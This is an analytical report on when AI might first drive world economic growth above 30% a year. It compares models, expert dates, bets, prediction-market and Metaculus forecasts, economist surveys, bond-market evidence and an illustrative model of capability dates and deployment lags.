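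years. To reach 30% in 2043, growth would have had to be about 6% in 2020, roughly twice what it was before the pandemic. Starting from 3%, the same rule gives about 2075.

Davidson, in *Some thoughts on David Roodman's model of economic growth*, asks whether to trust the model over the usual extrapolation, in which growth stays at 3% or less. To decide, he looks at models that explain why growth accelerated in the past. For most of history, more output fed more people, who had more ideas, which raised output again. In the past century or so, people in most of the world have had fewer children as they became richer. Models that include this change are consistent with growth not having risen since 1880. They also imply that growth could accelerate if more output again led to more workers, which AI might make possible.

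One can reject Roodman's 2043 date as a forecast and still expect explosive growth after AI arrives. His data contain no information about when AI will arrive, and his date falls in the 2040s by coincidence.

### People who have named a date

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued in his 2024 essays *Situational Awareness* that AI could bring growth of 30% a year or more, possibly by 2030. McCluskey expects such growth by 2040. Barnett told Erdil in March 2025 that it was about 20 years away, or slightly more. In spring 2025, Erdil and Besiroglu told Patel they expected it after 2045.

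Barnett's date for a growth spike is later than his date for human-level AI because he wasn't certain that the AI would be enough to cause one. If the chance that it is enough is 75%, then even if growth follows immediately, his probability of a spike reaches 50% only when he is two-thirds sure that the AI has arrived. A fairly small doubt about the economics can therefore make a median date years later.

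Cunningham (2025) collects published estimates in *Forecasts of AI & Economic Growth* and reports that Epoch AI's GATE model reaches 30% growth by 2035 on its default settings. Ege Erdil, GATE's lead author, said he did not personally expect American growth to average 30% over the following ten years. He had longer timelines and thought the model could be wrong.

These dates are weak evidence of what a typical expert believes, because someone who thinks a growth spike will never happen has no date to publish. Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu also gave their dates before the rapid progress of 2026, which would probably lead them to give earlier ones.

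### Two bets at four to one

In *Explosive Growth Bet*, the economist Caplan gives the terms of a bet he made with Barnett in 2023. If world output exceeds 130% of its previous yearly peak by January 2043, Caplan pays Barnett $2,000. Otherwise, Barnett pays Caplan $500. Both amounts rise and fall with the American stock market, because Caplan thought $2,000 would be trivial in 2043 if Barnett turned out to be right.

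A much larger bet dates from August 2026. According to *Bet on Explosive AI-Driven Growth* (2026), the philosopher William MacAskill, Samuel Albanie and Tom Cohen staked $60,000 on US real GDP per person growing at least 15% within a year by the end of 2033. The economist Benjamin Moll and Andrew Ho staked $240,000 against it. The rule compares each quarter with the highest quarter in the year before it, so a rebound from a recession doesn't count. Only humans count as persons, even if official statistics come to include AI systems.

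In both bets, the two sides break even if the probability is 20%. That figure lies between their views and need not be either side's estimate. The true break-even probability may be somewhat higher, because money is worth less to people who have become richer. If fast growth had doubled everyone's income by the time of payment and halved the value of a dollar to them, a four-to-one bet would break even at a probability of one in three.

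Growth of 15% per person in the United States is only about half the 30% that counts as a spike, and the world is very unlikely to reach 30% before the United States reaches 15%. Anyone who agrees with Moll should give a world spike by 2033 a much lower chance than 15% growth in the United States. Marginal Revolution's *A Big Bet on Explosive AI-Driven Growth* (2026) sides with Moll but calls the disagreement genuine. The bet ends a year before the late 2030s begin, though, so someone who expects a spike in 2037 could take either side.

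### Manifold

In May 2025, traders on Manifold, which uses play money, gave a 25% chance of a growth spike before 2035 in the market *Will the world economy grow by more than 30%*. In July, they gave a 45% chance of a spike before 2043 in another version of the market, where a comment quotes 36% for a spike before 2040.

Subtracting these prices gives 11% for the late 2030s and 9% for the first three years of the 2040s. On these numbers the 2040s are clearly the likelier period, and each of their early years is likelier than a year in the late 2030s. But the gap between these prices isn't a good basis for choosing a decade, because they come from different times and the person who quoted the 36% did so to point out an "arbitrage opportunity".

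The market for 2035 had 44 traders, and the one for 2043 had 30. The traders also had little reason to correct a wrong price. Suppose a trader thinks the chance of a spike before 2043 is 15%, while the market price implies 45%. She can pay 55 for a "no" share that pays 100 if there is no spike. Its expected value is 85, but she has to wait more than 17 years, so her expected return is only about 2.5% a year.

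Another market provides further evidence that these prices are mostly noise. In *Will the world economy grow by more than 10000%*, 14 traders gave a 14% chance that world output would grow more than a hundredfold in one year before 2035. Combined with the 25% chance of a growth spike, this implies that if there is a year of 30% growth before 2035, there will more likely than not be a hundredfold year too. Even Binder's fastest industrial explosion is far slower than that.

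### Metaculus

Metaculus asks people for probabilities and scores them on accuracy. Its question *In which year will the world's real GDP first exceed 130%* (2020) exactly matches the definition of a growth spike. In November 2025, the median answer was January 2055. By late February 2026 it was October 2059, according to a copy of the site's figures on Longterm Wiki. The question had 114 forecasters on both dates, so the shift of nearly five years probably came from a few people changing their minds or a change in how the site weighted old answers.

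The February figures put a quarter of the probability before August 2038 and another quarter between then and October 2059. Spreading each quarter evenly over its years gives the late 2030s about 9% and the 2040s about 12%. The 2040s are therefore likelier overall, though the late 2030s have a higher average probability per year. This calculation is crude, but the forecasters at least considered the right event.

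Other Metaculus forecasters disagree with the February figures, which imply about a 30% chance of a growth spike by January 2043. *Will Bryan Caplan win his bet* (2024) gives Caplan an 85% chance, which leaves 15% for a spike by that date. Manifold's traders said 45%.

The gap is even wider for the century as a whole. In June 2026, the related questions listed under Metaculus' *What will the world real GDP growth rate be in 2030?* showed a median of 11.3% for the century's highest annual growth rate. Another copy of that page, whose main question Barnett wrote, shows an upper quartile of 30.1%. That implies about a one-in-four chance that growth ever exceeds 30% this century, while the question about the date implies nearly two in three.

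Forecasts of when general AI will arrive imply much earlier dates than direct forecasts of growth. In October 2026, Metaculus' median date for the first general AI system was November 2030, two years earlier than its median in July. Metaculus' *How many years before (or after) AGI is developed* put the first year with output 25% above every earlier year about 3.4 years after AGI. Together these suggest early 2034, some 25 years before the median date for 30% growth. However, the October page also has a median of only 7.4% for world growth five years after AGI.

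These answers can differ without anyone being irrational, because different people answered them, the medians of two separate questions don't strictly add up, and a system that passes Metaculus's tests for general AI might still be unable to do many jobs. The question on the gap also leaves little room for people who think fast growth will never come. Metaculus' *If human-level artificial intelligence is developed, will World GDP grow* (2020) handles that better by asking whether growth will reach 30% within 15 years of human-level AI. Its 174 forecasters put the chance at 58%, which leaves 42% for growth that reaches 30% later or never.

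At least two of the questions give similar probabilities. In *Will there be a 4 year interval in which world output doubles*, Kiely (2020) asks whether growth will average 19% a year for four years before 2050, and the answer was a 43% probability. The question about the date implies a probability close to 40% for a growth spike by 2050. The events differ, since output could double in four years without growth reaching 30% in any single year.

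| Who | When | Event | Date or probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Roodman's model | 2020 | World growth of 30% a year | 50% by 2043 |
| Aschenbrenner | 2024 | Growth of 30% a year | Possible by 2030 |
| Barnett | March 2025 | Growth above 30% a year | About 2045 or slightly later |
| Erdil and Besiroglu | Spring 2025 | Explosive growth | After 2045 |
| McCluskey | 2026 | Growth of at least 30% | By 2040 |
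| Caplan and Barnett's bet | 2023 | World growth spike by January 2043 | 20% is break-even |
| Moll and MacAskill's bet | August 2026 | US GDP per person up 15% in a year by end of 2033 | 20% is break-even |
| Manifold | May 2025 | World growth spike before 2035 | 25% |
| Manifold | July 2025 | World growth spike before 2043 | 45% |
| Metaculus | 2024 or later | World growth spike by January 2043 | 15% |
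| Metaculus, via Longterm Wiki | February 2026 | Year of first world growth spike | Median October 2059 |
| Metaculus, via Longterm Wiki | February 2026 | Transformative AI | Median May 2040 |
| Metaculus | Late 2025 | World growth of 30% within 15 years of human-level AI | 58% |
| Metaculus | July 2026 | Time from AGI to a year of 25% growth | Median 3.4 years |
| Metaculus | June 2026 | Highest world growth rate this century | Median 11.3% |

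Transformative AI usually means AI that changes the world about as much as the Industrial Revolution did, so a forecast of when it arrives isn't a forecast of when GDP growth will reach 30%. The median forecast in Metaculus' *When will we have transformative AI?* (2023) has also varied. It was May 2042 in November 2025 and February 2039 in another reading, which is probably older.

### What economists expect

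Many economists have estimated how much AI of roughly today's ability will add to growth over about ten years, which is a narrower question. The lowest estimate in Cunningham's collection is 0.07 percentage points a year, from Daron Acemoglu of MIT. Acemoglu assumes that AI can affect 20% of tasks and that firms will find it profitable to automate 23% of those within ten years, or 4.6% of all tasks. If AI cuts labour costs on these by 27%, total factor productivity rises by at most 0.71% over the decade. This result depends almost entirely on the 4.6%, so it doesn't apply if AI can do nearly everything. Anton Korinek and Donghyun Suh modelled full automation within 20 years and found that growth rises to about 18% a year, still well short of 30%.

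*Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey about both AI and growth, which the Federal Reserve Bank of Chicago and the Forecasting Research Institute ran jointly from October 2025 to February 2026. Respondents chose between three descriptions of AI in 2030. In the slow scenario, AI is a capable assistant. In the moderate one, it can do almost any five-day freelance software job. In the rapid one, it surpasses people at most cognitive and physical tasks, and robots can help in any home or factory in the world. An ability counted only if AI was as cheap and reliable as a person.

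Without assuming any scenario, the median economist expected US growth of 2.5% a year in both 2025–2029 and 2045–2049. The other groups' medians for the later period were at most 3%. Even 2.5% is optimistic by official standards, since the two other long-range forecasts in the paper's comparison are 1.3% and 1.6%.

The table shows what each group expected if AI progress was rapid. The last column is the median of the growth rates that people thought had a 10% chance of being exceeded.

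| Group | People | Median chance of rapid progress | Median growth, 2045–2049 | 90th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Economists | 69 | 10% | 3.5% | 7.0% |
| AI experts | 52 | 15% | 5.3% | 9.3% |
| Superforecasters | 38 | 10% | 4.0% | 7.0% |
| General public | 401 | 19% | 4.5% | 7.1% |

In the rapid scenario, something close to the capability date falls in 2030, so these forecasts are for a period 15 to 19 years later. The 3.5% growth they give is less than the roughly 5% the simplest model gives when machines no cheaper than today's capital replace every worker. The economists must think either that organisations will still be adopting AI in the late 2040s or that something else will hold output back.

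Their written reasons suggest both. They most often mentioned slow and uneven diffusion, with electricity, cars and personal computers as examples of technologies that took decades to raise productivity. They also cited trade wars, climate change, ageing populations, lower immigration, and shortages of energy, chips and data centres. Some thought very capable AI could itself reduce output by causing unrest or driving many people out of the workforce.

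The argument that adoption takes time is weaker here than for a new invention, because in the rapid scenario AI is already good and cheap enough to use. Karger and colleagues also suspect that respondents relied too heavily on past growth figures, which the survey displayed prominently. Still, the economists spent an average of about eight hours on the survey, so their forecast of gradual adoption over 20 years is not a careless mistake.

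### What the survey can't tell us about a spike

The survey asked only about five-year average growth, which can hide a single year of 30% growth. If growth is 30% in one year and 3% in each of the other four, the average is 7.9%. The median economist gives a 10% chance that growth will average above 7% in 2045–2049, even with rapid AI progress, so a 30% year in that period should be less likely than that. The median AI expert's 90th percentile is 9.3%, which allows a somewhat higher chance of such a year, although five steady years of about 9% growth would also produce that average.

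People could enter any growth rate, but when Karger and colleagues combined the answers into one distribution per group, they capped growth at 10% so that a few extreme forecasts wouldn't dominate the measured spread. Forecasts of 15% and 30% therefore both count as 10% in the combined results, which can't give a probability for 30% growth.

Individual answers varied widely around the medians. Assuming rapid progress, a quarter of the AI experts expected growth to average at least 10% in 2045–2049. A quarter of them also put their 90th percentile at 15.9% or higher, a rate at which output more than doubles in five years. A minority of these experts evidently consider a growth spike a serious possibility in the late 2040s. The survey didn't cover 2030 to 2044, so we don't know how many would have put it earlier.

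Karger and colleagues invited 4,866 experts, and only about 3% completed the survey. The economists who responded were younger and more often European than those invited. Reweighting the answers for experience and geography changed the results little, but it can't correct for economists who ignored the invitation because they find AI dull or absurd. The final sample includes only 27 people from AI companies.

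Among economists in the survey, differing views about how fast AI will progress explain about 0.3% of the variation in growth forecasts for 2045–2049. Differing views about what AI of a given ability will do to the economy explain 19%, and most of the rest is each person's own uncertainty. This is evidence against Cunningham's argument that people who disagree about AI and growth mostly disagree about how capable AI will become. But the scenarios are broad, and two people who assume "rapid" progress may imagine quite different machines, so some of the 19% could reflect disagreement about capability.

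A similar survey by the Forecasting Research Institute in February 2026 supports Karger and colleagues. The median economist gave rapid progress a 20% chance, double the figure in the first survey, but the overall forecast for GDP growth in 2045–2049 was only 3.0%. News of better AI may not be enough to persuade many economists to expect a growth spike in the late 2030s or the 2040s.

### Interest rates

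Bond markets have far more money behind them than any forecasting site. Trevor Chow, Basil Halperin and Zachary Mazlish used them in *AGI and the EMH* (2023), whose title refers to the efficient-market hypothesis, the idea that prices reflect what investors know. People who expect to be much richer later have less reason to save now, and so do people who expect AI to kill everyone. Less saving raises interest rates. In the standard formula, the real interest rate is

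$$r = \rho + \gamma g,$$

where *ρ* measures impatience, *g* is expected growth in consumption, and *γ* measures how quickly extra money loses its value to people as they get richer. With *ρ* = 1% and *γ* = 1, growth of 2% gives a rate of 3%, and growth of 30% gives a rate of 31%.

When Chow and his co-authors were writing, the US government could borrow for 30 years at about 1.5% above inflation. They concluded that either transformative AI was a long way off or markets were badly wrong. A trader who thought markets were wrong could bet on higher rates and profit once other investors changed their minds, even if the AI had not yet arrived.

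This is good evidence against near-certainty of an early explosion, but it can't rule out a moderate chance. Suppose that with probability *p* a bond's repayment will be worth nothing to its owner, because she is fabulously rich or dead by then. She will pay only 1 − *p* of its normal price today, which raises the yearly return over *T* years by

$$\frac{-\ln(1-p)}{T}.$$

A 20% chance of sustained 30% growth would add at most 0.7 percentage points to the yield on a 30-year bond that pays only at the end, and a 50% chance would add at most 2.3. A 50% chance of a single year of 30% growth, with ordinary growth before and after it, would add far less, about 0.4 points if *γ* = 1.

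By 2025 the 30-year real rate had risen to around 2.5%. If the prospect of explosive growth or a catastrophe explained the whole rise, the formula would imply a probability of at least 26%. But governments were also borrowing heavily and central banks were selling bonds, and there is no reliable way to separate these causes.

Others have questioned whether rates should rise with growth. Workers who expect AI to take their jobs may save more, which lowers rates. If new products keep appearing, as in Trammell's examples, extra money may also keep its value as people get richer, which makes *γ* smaller. In Caleb Maresca's (2025) model, by contrast, people who own more wealth when AI arrives get a larger share of the AI workforce, so they compete for capital beforehand and will lend only at much higher rates, with one-year rates of 10–16% instead of about 3%. If he is right, the low rates of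 the early 2020s are stronger evidence that investors did not expect such AI soon.

Isaiah Andrews and Maryam Farboodi (2025) studied changes in yields instead of their level. Around the release of major AI models in 2023 and 2024, long-term US yields typically fell and stayed lower for weeks. If each release had made investors more confident of explosive growth, yields should have risen. Investors may have lowered their growth forecasts, or decided that utopia and extinction were both less likely than they had thought. With so few releases, unrelated economic news could also have had a large effect on the result. The study ends before the rapid progress of 2026, so it can't show whether bond investors have since changed their minds.

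## How the parts combine into a probability for each period

Every published date for a growth spike depends on a capability date, a deployment lag and a chance that no spike ever comes, but few forecasters show how they combined the three. This report uses its own small model to illustrate how these parts interact. The model's inputs are round numbers, so its results aren't a forecast.

In the model, a spike comes *L* years after the capability date, and it happens at all with probability *q*. The time from the start of 2027 to the capability date is lognormal, meaning that its logarithm follows a bell curve. This suits a date that can't lie in the past but could be a very long way off. If the median wait is *m* years and the standard deviation of the logarithm is 0.8, there is about a two-thirds chance that the wait will be between *m*/2.2 and 2.2*m* years. The probability of a spike before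 the start of year *T* is then

$$q\,\Phi\!\left(\frac{\ln\big((T-2027-L)/m\big)}{0.8}\right),$$

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, which any spreadsheet can calculate.

*q* is 0.75 throughout, which is on the high side. Erdil and Besiroglu gave about even odds of explosive growth by 2100, and forecasters on Metaculus have given 57% or 58% to 30% growth within 15 years of human-level AI. The remaining quarter covers several outcomes. AI might never be able to do nearly all paid work. It might raise output enormously but too slowly; a tenfold gain over 30 years, for example, is growth of only 8% a year. It might also kill everyone before growth reaches 30%. *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* (2026) quotes the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky, who mainly expects growth to stay at about 5% a year until that happens. Potlogea and Ho find it hard to justify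 a chance as extreme as below 1% or above 99% by the end of the century, but their view allows almost any value in between.

### Three cases

Suppose the median capability date is the start of 2033, so *m* is 6, and the lag is three years. For a spike to come before 2035, AI has to become capable before 2032, within five years. The formula gives ln(5/6)/0.8 = −0.23, which corresponds to a probability of 41% under the normal distribution, and multiplying by 0.75 gives 31%. The same steps give 55% for a spike before 2040, so the probability for the late 2030s is the difference, about 25%.

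| Case | Median capability date | Lag | Before 2035 | Late 2030s | 2040s | Later or never |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early AI, short lag | 2033 | 3 years | 31% | 25% | 15% | 30% |
| Early AI, long lag | 2033 | 8 years | 0% | 31% | 35% | 34% |
| Later AI | 2039 | 5 years | 3% | 20% | 29% | 48% |

(Rounding can make a row add up to 101%.) A 2033 median roughly matches the shortest published timelines for AI research plus a few years for robots. A three-year lag requires both organisations and factories to move quickly, while an eight-year lag allows for slow adoption or a long shortage of machines.

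With early AI, lengthening the lag from three years to eight makes the 2040s likelier than the late 2030s. The 31% from before 2035 moves into the late 2030s, and the 25% from the late 2030s moves into the 2040s, where another 10% from later capability dates brings the total to 35%. As the lag grows, the probability for the late 2030s first rises, from 25% at three years to 37% at seven, because early spikes move into the period faster than later ones leave it. The 2040s become likelier only when the lag reaches about 7.7 years.

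With a three-year lag, the two periods are equally likely if the median capability date is the start of 2037. With a five-year lag, they tie if the median is late 2035, and with an eight-year lag, if it is the middle of 2032. If the median is 2039, the 2040s are likelier even with no lag.

*q* multiplies the probabilities of both periods, so it doesn't affect which is likelier. Someone who accepts early AI and a short lag but gives a spike only a 25% chance of ever happening would put 8% on the late 2030s and 5% on the 2040s. People can therefore agree on which period is likelier while disagreeing completely about whether to expect a spike. *q* would affect the comparison if it depended on the date. The two periods would then tie if a spike were about 1.7 times as likely to follow from the later capability dates as from the earlier ones.

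A forecaster who is unsure about the lag can average the rows. With a 2033 median and equal odds on lags of three and eight years, the probabilities are 15% before 2035, 28% in the late 2030s, 25% in the 2040s and 32% for later or never.

### How wide the range should be

The spread of 0.8 matters more than it looks, and the expert panel in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) provides one check on it. Assuming that AI able to outperform professionals at non-physical work arrives before 2100, the panel gives a 25% chance that it arrives before 2039, 50% before 2050 and 75% before 2065. A lognormal curve through the first and last of these dates has a spread of about 0.85. But the panel's median of 2050 is much later than the median in any of the three cases. With that median and a five-year lag, the model gives the late 2030s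 7% and the 2040s 21%, before adding any time for robots.

Other evidence suggests a wider spread. In *Q2.5 2026 timelines update* (2026), Brendan Halstead of the AI Futures Project estimates a 60% chance that an automated coder will arrive by January 2030 and an 80% chance by January 2035. A lognormal curve fitted to those two numbers has a spread of about 1.6. The model's probabilities were higher, at 70% and nearly 90%, and he lowered both partly to allow for factors that might be missing from the model.

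Li, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *The Singularity Has a Distribution*, explain how a very long tail can arise even when an explosion is certain to happen eventually. In their model of automated AI research, the wait is inversely proportional to how far the feedback exceeds the strength it needs to sustain an acceleration. If it might exceed that threshold by only a hair, the wait might be enormous. They illustrate this with a published range for the strength of the feedback. The chance that it is strong enough comes out at 74%. If it is, the median wait is 17 months, but there is a 15% chance that the wait exceeds five years and a 7% chance that it exceeds ten. The average wait is infinite, so an average date would tell us nothing here. (They stress that these numbers illustrate the mathematics and don't forecast real AI development.)

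Simply raising the spread from 0.8 to 1.6, however, would go too far. With a 2033 median, it would imply a 13% chance that AI and robots can do nearly all paid work by the end of 2027, which is far too high because factories couldn't build the robots in time. At 0.8 the chance is about 1%. Stretching only the dates after the median, say to a spread of 1.2, is more sensible, and it moves probability from the 2040s into later decades. With early AI and a long lag, the late 2030s then lead the 2040s by 31% to 28%, whereas before they trailed by 31% to 35%. With later AI, the 2040s still lead, by 24% to 20%. So five extra years of lag put the 2040s narrowly ahead when AI comes early, but a fairly small change in the shape of the curve reverses that result.

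### The likeliest year and the median year

With early AI and a long lag, or with later AI, the first year of 30% growth is more likely to come in the 2040s than in the late 2030s because the 2040s include more years. With early AI and a long lag, the yearly chance averages 6.1% in the late 2030s and 3.5% in the 2040s. With later AI, the averages are 4.0% and 2.9%. In both cases the most likely year is 2038, and the yearly chance keeps falling through the 2040s, from 4.0% in 2040 to 1.9% in 2049 with later AI.

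| Case | Likeliest year | Median if a spike happens | Overall median |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early AI, short lag | 2033 | start of 2036 | mid-2038 |
| Early AI, long lag | 2038 | start of 2041 | mid-2043 |
| Later AI | 2038 | start of 2044 | end of 2048 |

The likeliest year comes before the median because a lognormal curve rises quickly and falls slowly, so more than half of the probability lies after the peak. The overall median is later again, because it has to make up for the chance of "never". If *F* is the share of possible spike dates that have passed by a given year, the overall probability reaches one half when

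$$qF = \tfrac{1}{2}, \qquad F = \frac{1}{2 \times 0.75} = \frac{2}{3}.$$

So the overall median is the date by which a spike would have happened in two-thirds of the cases where one ever happens. If *q* fell to 0.6, *F* would have to reach five-sixths. With early AI and a short lag, that would move the overall median from 2038 to 2043, although the timing of a spike, if one happens, would be unchanged. If *q* were below one half, there would be no overall median, because *F* would have to exceed one.

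The same calculation moves the Forecasting Research Institute panel's median for AGI from 2050 to about 2056. The Metaculus forecasts for the century's fastest year of growth imply only about a one-in-four chance of a year above 30%, so they give no overall median.

### Why medians don't add up

Adding one group's median date for capable AI to another group's median lag usually gives too early a forecast, even if both groups are right. Suppose AI takes 2, 6 or 20 years to become capable and the lag after that is 1, 3 or 10 years, with each possibility equally likely and the two unrelated. The medians are 6 and 3, which add up to 9. But the nine possible totals are 3, 5, 7, 9, 12, 16, 21, 23 and 30 years, so the median total is 12. It is higher because a long wait at either stage makes the total long, even if the other stage is quick.

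If short waits always came with short lags, the only possible totals would be 3, 9 and 30, and the sum of the medians would equal the median total, 9. If the shortest wait always came with the longest lag, and the longest wait with the shortest lag, the totals would be 12, 9 and 21, and the median would again be 12.

A forecast can have a median time for each step but no median date for the first year of 30% growth, because either step might never happen. For example, someone might give capable AI a 70% chance of ever arriving, and 30% growth a 70% chance of following it. The chance of both is only 49%, so the forecast has no median date for 30% growth.

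Adding a median lag to someone's AGI date also ignores how uncertain the lag is. In a 2025 copy of the Metaculus question about the time from AGI to the first year of 25% growth, the median was about four years, but the middle half of the distribution ran from almost two years *before* AGI to nearly 15 years after it.

A sound method is to draw a date and a lag together many times, add each pair, and count how many totals fall in each period. The AI Futures Project does this for the step from an automated coder to AI that matches top experts at virtually all cognitive work. In *Q2.5 2026 timelines update*, Halstead also adjusts the simulated gaps by hand. With equal odds, he caps each gap at two, five or ten years or leaves it uncapped, because the model leaves out the automation of hardware research. He gives each gap a one-in-four chance of a six-month minimum, in case some research steps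 can't run in parallel.

### When the lag depends on the date

The model so far uses the same lag no matter when AI arrives, but the lag would probably be longer if AI came early, when firms were less prepared and chips and robots scarcer. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) adds that organised opposition, including movements for a pause, could slow deployment however good the technology is. Opposition might well be strongest if AI arrived suddenly.

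Other arguments suggest a link in the opposite direction. Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* expects slower progress after the automation of AI research if that automation comes late. Davidson's later work on AI takeoff supports this. His model, as Coefficient Giving summarises it, has a median of three years between AI that could readily do 20% of cognitive tasks and AI that could do all of them. He assumed that training the more capable AI would take about 10<sup>36</sup> computing operations with the algorithms of 2020. According to *What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff speeds*, if he had assumed 10<sup>31</sup>, which would bring that AI sooner, he would have given a 70% chance to less than three years and 40% to less than one. These estimates are for the time between two levels of AI ability, so they are only weak evidence of how quickly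 firms and factories would respond.

To illustrate the link between the capability date and the lag, we assume a median capability date of 2033 and a lag of five years at that date. In the second row of the table, the lag is 0.4 years longer for each year before 2033 that AI becomes capable and 0.4 years shorter for each year after, with a minimum of one year. The lag is therefore 6.2 years if AI becomes capable in 2030 and 2.2 years if it becomes capable in 2040. The third row reverses the link, so the lag is shorter when AI becomes capable earlier.

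| Lag | Before 2035 | Late 2030s | 2040s | Later or never |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always five years | 14% | 34% | 21% | 31% |
| Longer if AI arrives early | 1% | 52% | 18% | 29% |
| Shorter if AI arrives early | 22% | 24% | 20% | 35% |

If the lag is longer when AI arrives early, the possible spike dates fall closer together, which raises the probability of whichever period contains the middle of the range. Here that is the late 2030s, which gain 18 percentage points, 13 of them from the years before 2035. If the median capability date is 2039 instead, the same kind of link raises the 2040s from 29% to 47% and cuts the late 2030s from 20% to 12%. The link therefore makes the answer more decisive without favouring either period in general.

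For organisations and hardware, the squeeze is the more plausible of the two links. That judgement matters less than the size of the effect, which is larger than most differences between published estimates of the lag.

Adding a lag at the end is a simplification. Delays in adoption by businesses and institutions such as bakeries and hospitals mostly move the spike later, but some delays also slow the research that produces capable AI, which changes the shape of the acceleration. Li and colleagues show that if every improvement takes a fixed time to reach the AIs doing the research, capability never becomes infinite in their model, however strong the feedback, but it still grows extremely fast. With a delay of three months, the logarithm of capability doubles about every six months.

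### Growth in the years before a spike

If growth accelerates gradually, it must pass through rates the world has not seen before. Suppose the growth rate doubles every two years until it reaches 30%. A spike in 2038 would then require growth of about 15% in 2036, 7.5% in 2034 and 3.75% in 2032. For a spike in 2045, the same rates come seven years later. In the sudden version, growth is still at a normal rate of about 3% two years before the spike, rises to 7.5% the year before it, and then reaches 30%.

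| World growth in | Gradual, spike in 2038 | Sudden, spike in 2038 | Gradual, spike in 2045 | Sudden, spike in 2045 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2032 | 3.75% | 3% | 3% | 3% |
| 2034 | 7.5% | 3% | 3% | 3% |
| 2036 | 15% | 3% | 3% | 3% |
| 2037 | 21% | 7.5% | 3% | 3% |
| 2038 | 30% | 30% | 3% | 3% |
| 2039 | | | 3.75% | 3% |
| 2041 | | | 7.5% | 3% |
| 2043 | | | 15% | 3% |
| 2044 | | | 21% | 7.5% |
| 2045 | | | 30% | 30% |

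On the gradual path to 2038, growth in 2032 would look like an ordinary good year. The first unmistakable sign would be growth of 7.5% in 2034, higher than in any year in the World Bank's series. Statisticians would publish that figure in 2035, three years before growth reached 30%. In June 2026, the median Metaculus forecast for world growth in 2030 was 4.39%, somewhat above normal. If growth then accelerated at the same pace as on this path, it would first pass 30% in 2036, but a 4.4% year could just as easily be a boom that fades.

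Even a very high growth rate isn't enough by itself to predict when growth will first reach 30%. *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* includes a scenario in which world growth rises in a straight line from about 2% in 2026 to 18% in 2045. Growth passes 10% in 2036, and on the gradual path a spike comes three years after growth reaches that rate. But if the straight line continued, growth wouldn't reach 30% until about 2060. It takes several years of figures to tell whether growth is rising by a constant amount or by a constant percentage. Another scenario in the paper, based on Aschenbrenner's predictions, has growth jump from 2% in 2026 to 15% in 2027 and 30% in 2028, which would leave no time to collect those figures.

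The faster the AI-driven part of the economy grows, the less warning GDP gives of a 30% year. *A "slow takeoff" might still look fast* argues that this part could accelerate for years while it was too small to affect the total, so that even slow technological progress would appear in GDP as a jump. Suppose the AI part grows 2.6-fold a year, as the world's computing capacity recently has, while everything else grows by 3% and relative prices stay the same. Total growth reaches 30% when the AI part makes up 17% of the previous year's output. Growth is 15% one year earlier and 8% two years earlier. If the AI part grows tenfold a year, it needs only a 3% share to bring total growth to 30%, and growth the year before is just 6%. So the argument holds if the AI part grows tenfold a year, but at 2.6-fold there would be about two years of unusually high growth first.

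In 2018, the AI researcher Paul Christiano proposed calling change gradual, rather than sudden, if world output doubles over some four-year period before it first doubles in a single year. AI Impacts' *Precedents for economic n-year doubling before 4n-year doubling* (2020) applied the equivalent test to every speed of doubling in estimates of past world output and found only two exceptions to gradual change, one between 4,000 and 3,000 BC and a less certain one around the beginning of agriculture. A sudden spike followed by even faster growth would therefore break a pattern about 5,000 years old, although the estimates for most of that time are rough.

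However, the test wouldn't give advance notice of a spike. On the gradual path to 2038, output first doubles over four years between 2034 and 2038, so the doubling is complete only in the year of the spike. If growth keeps accelerating at the same pace, the first one-year doubling comes in 2042.

National figures would probably give earlier warning than world ones. Two commenters on *Against GDP as a metric for timelines and takeoff speeds* agree that the GDP of the most advanced countries is a better measure, since growth should accelerate there first. Progress in AI research should accelerate earlier still, but even that may be hard to recognise in time. Li and colleagues calculate how many improvements an observer must see to tell whether progress is steady or accelerating. If each improvement doubles AI's capability and the first is expected to take four and a half months, the observer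 needs about eight doublings to reach a 5% error rate. By then only about two of an expected 19 months remain. The calculation also assumes that the observer knows the initial speed and exactly how strong the acceleration would be, which nobody watching real AI companies does.

With a median date of 2033 for AI being able to do nearly all paid work, and a three-year lag before 30% growth, the late 2030s start out well ahead of the 2040s. But if AI still couldn't do nearly all paid work at the start of 2035, growth could reach 30% before 2040 only if AI gained that ability within the next two years. The 2040s would then be about twice as likely as the late 2030s.
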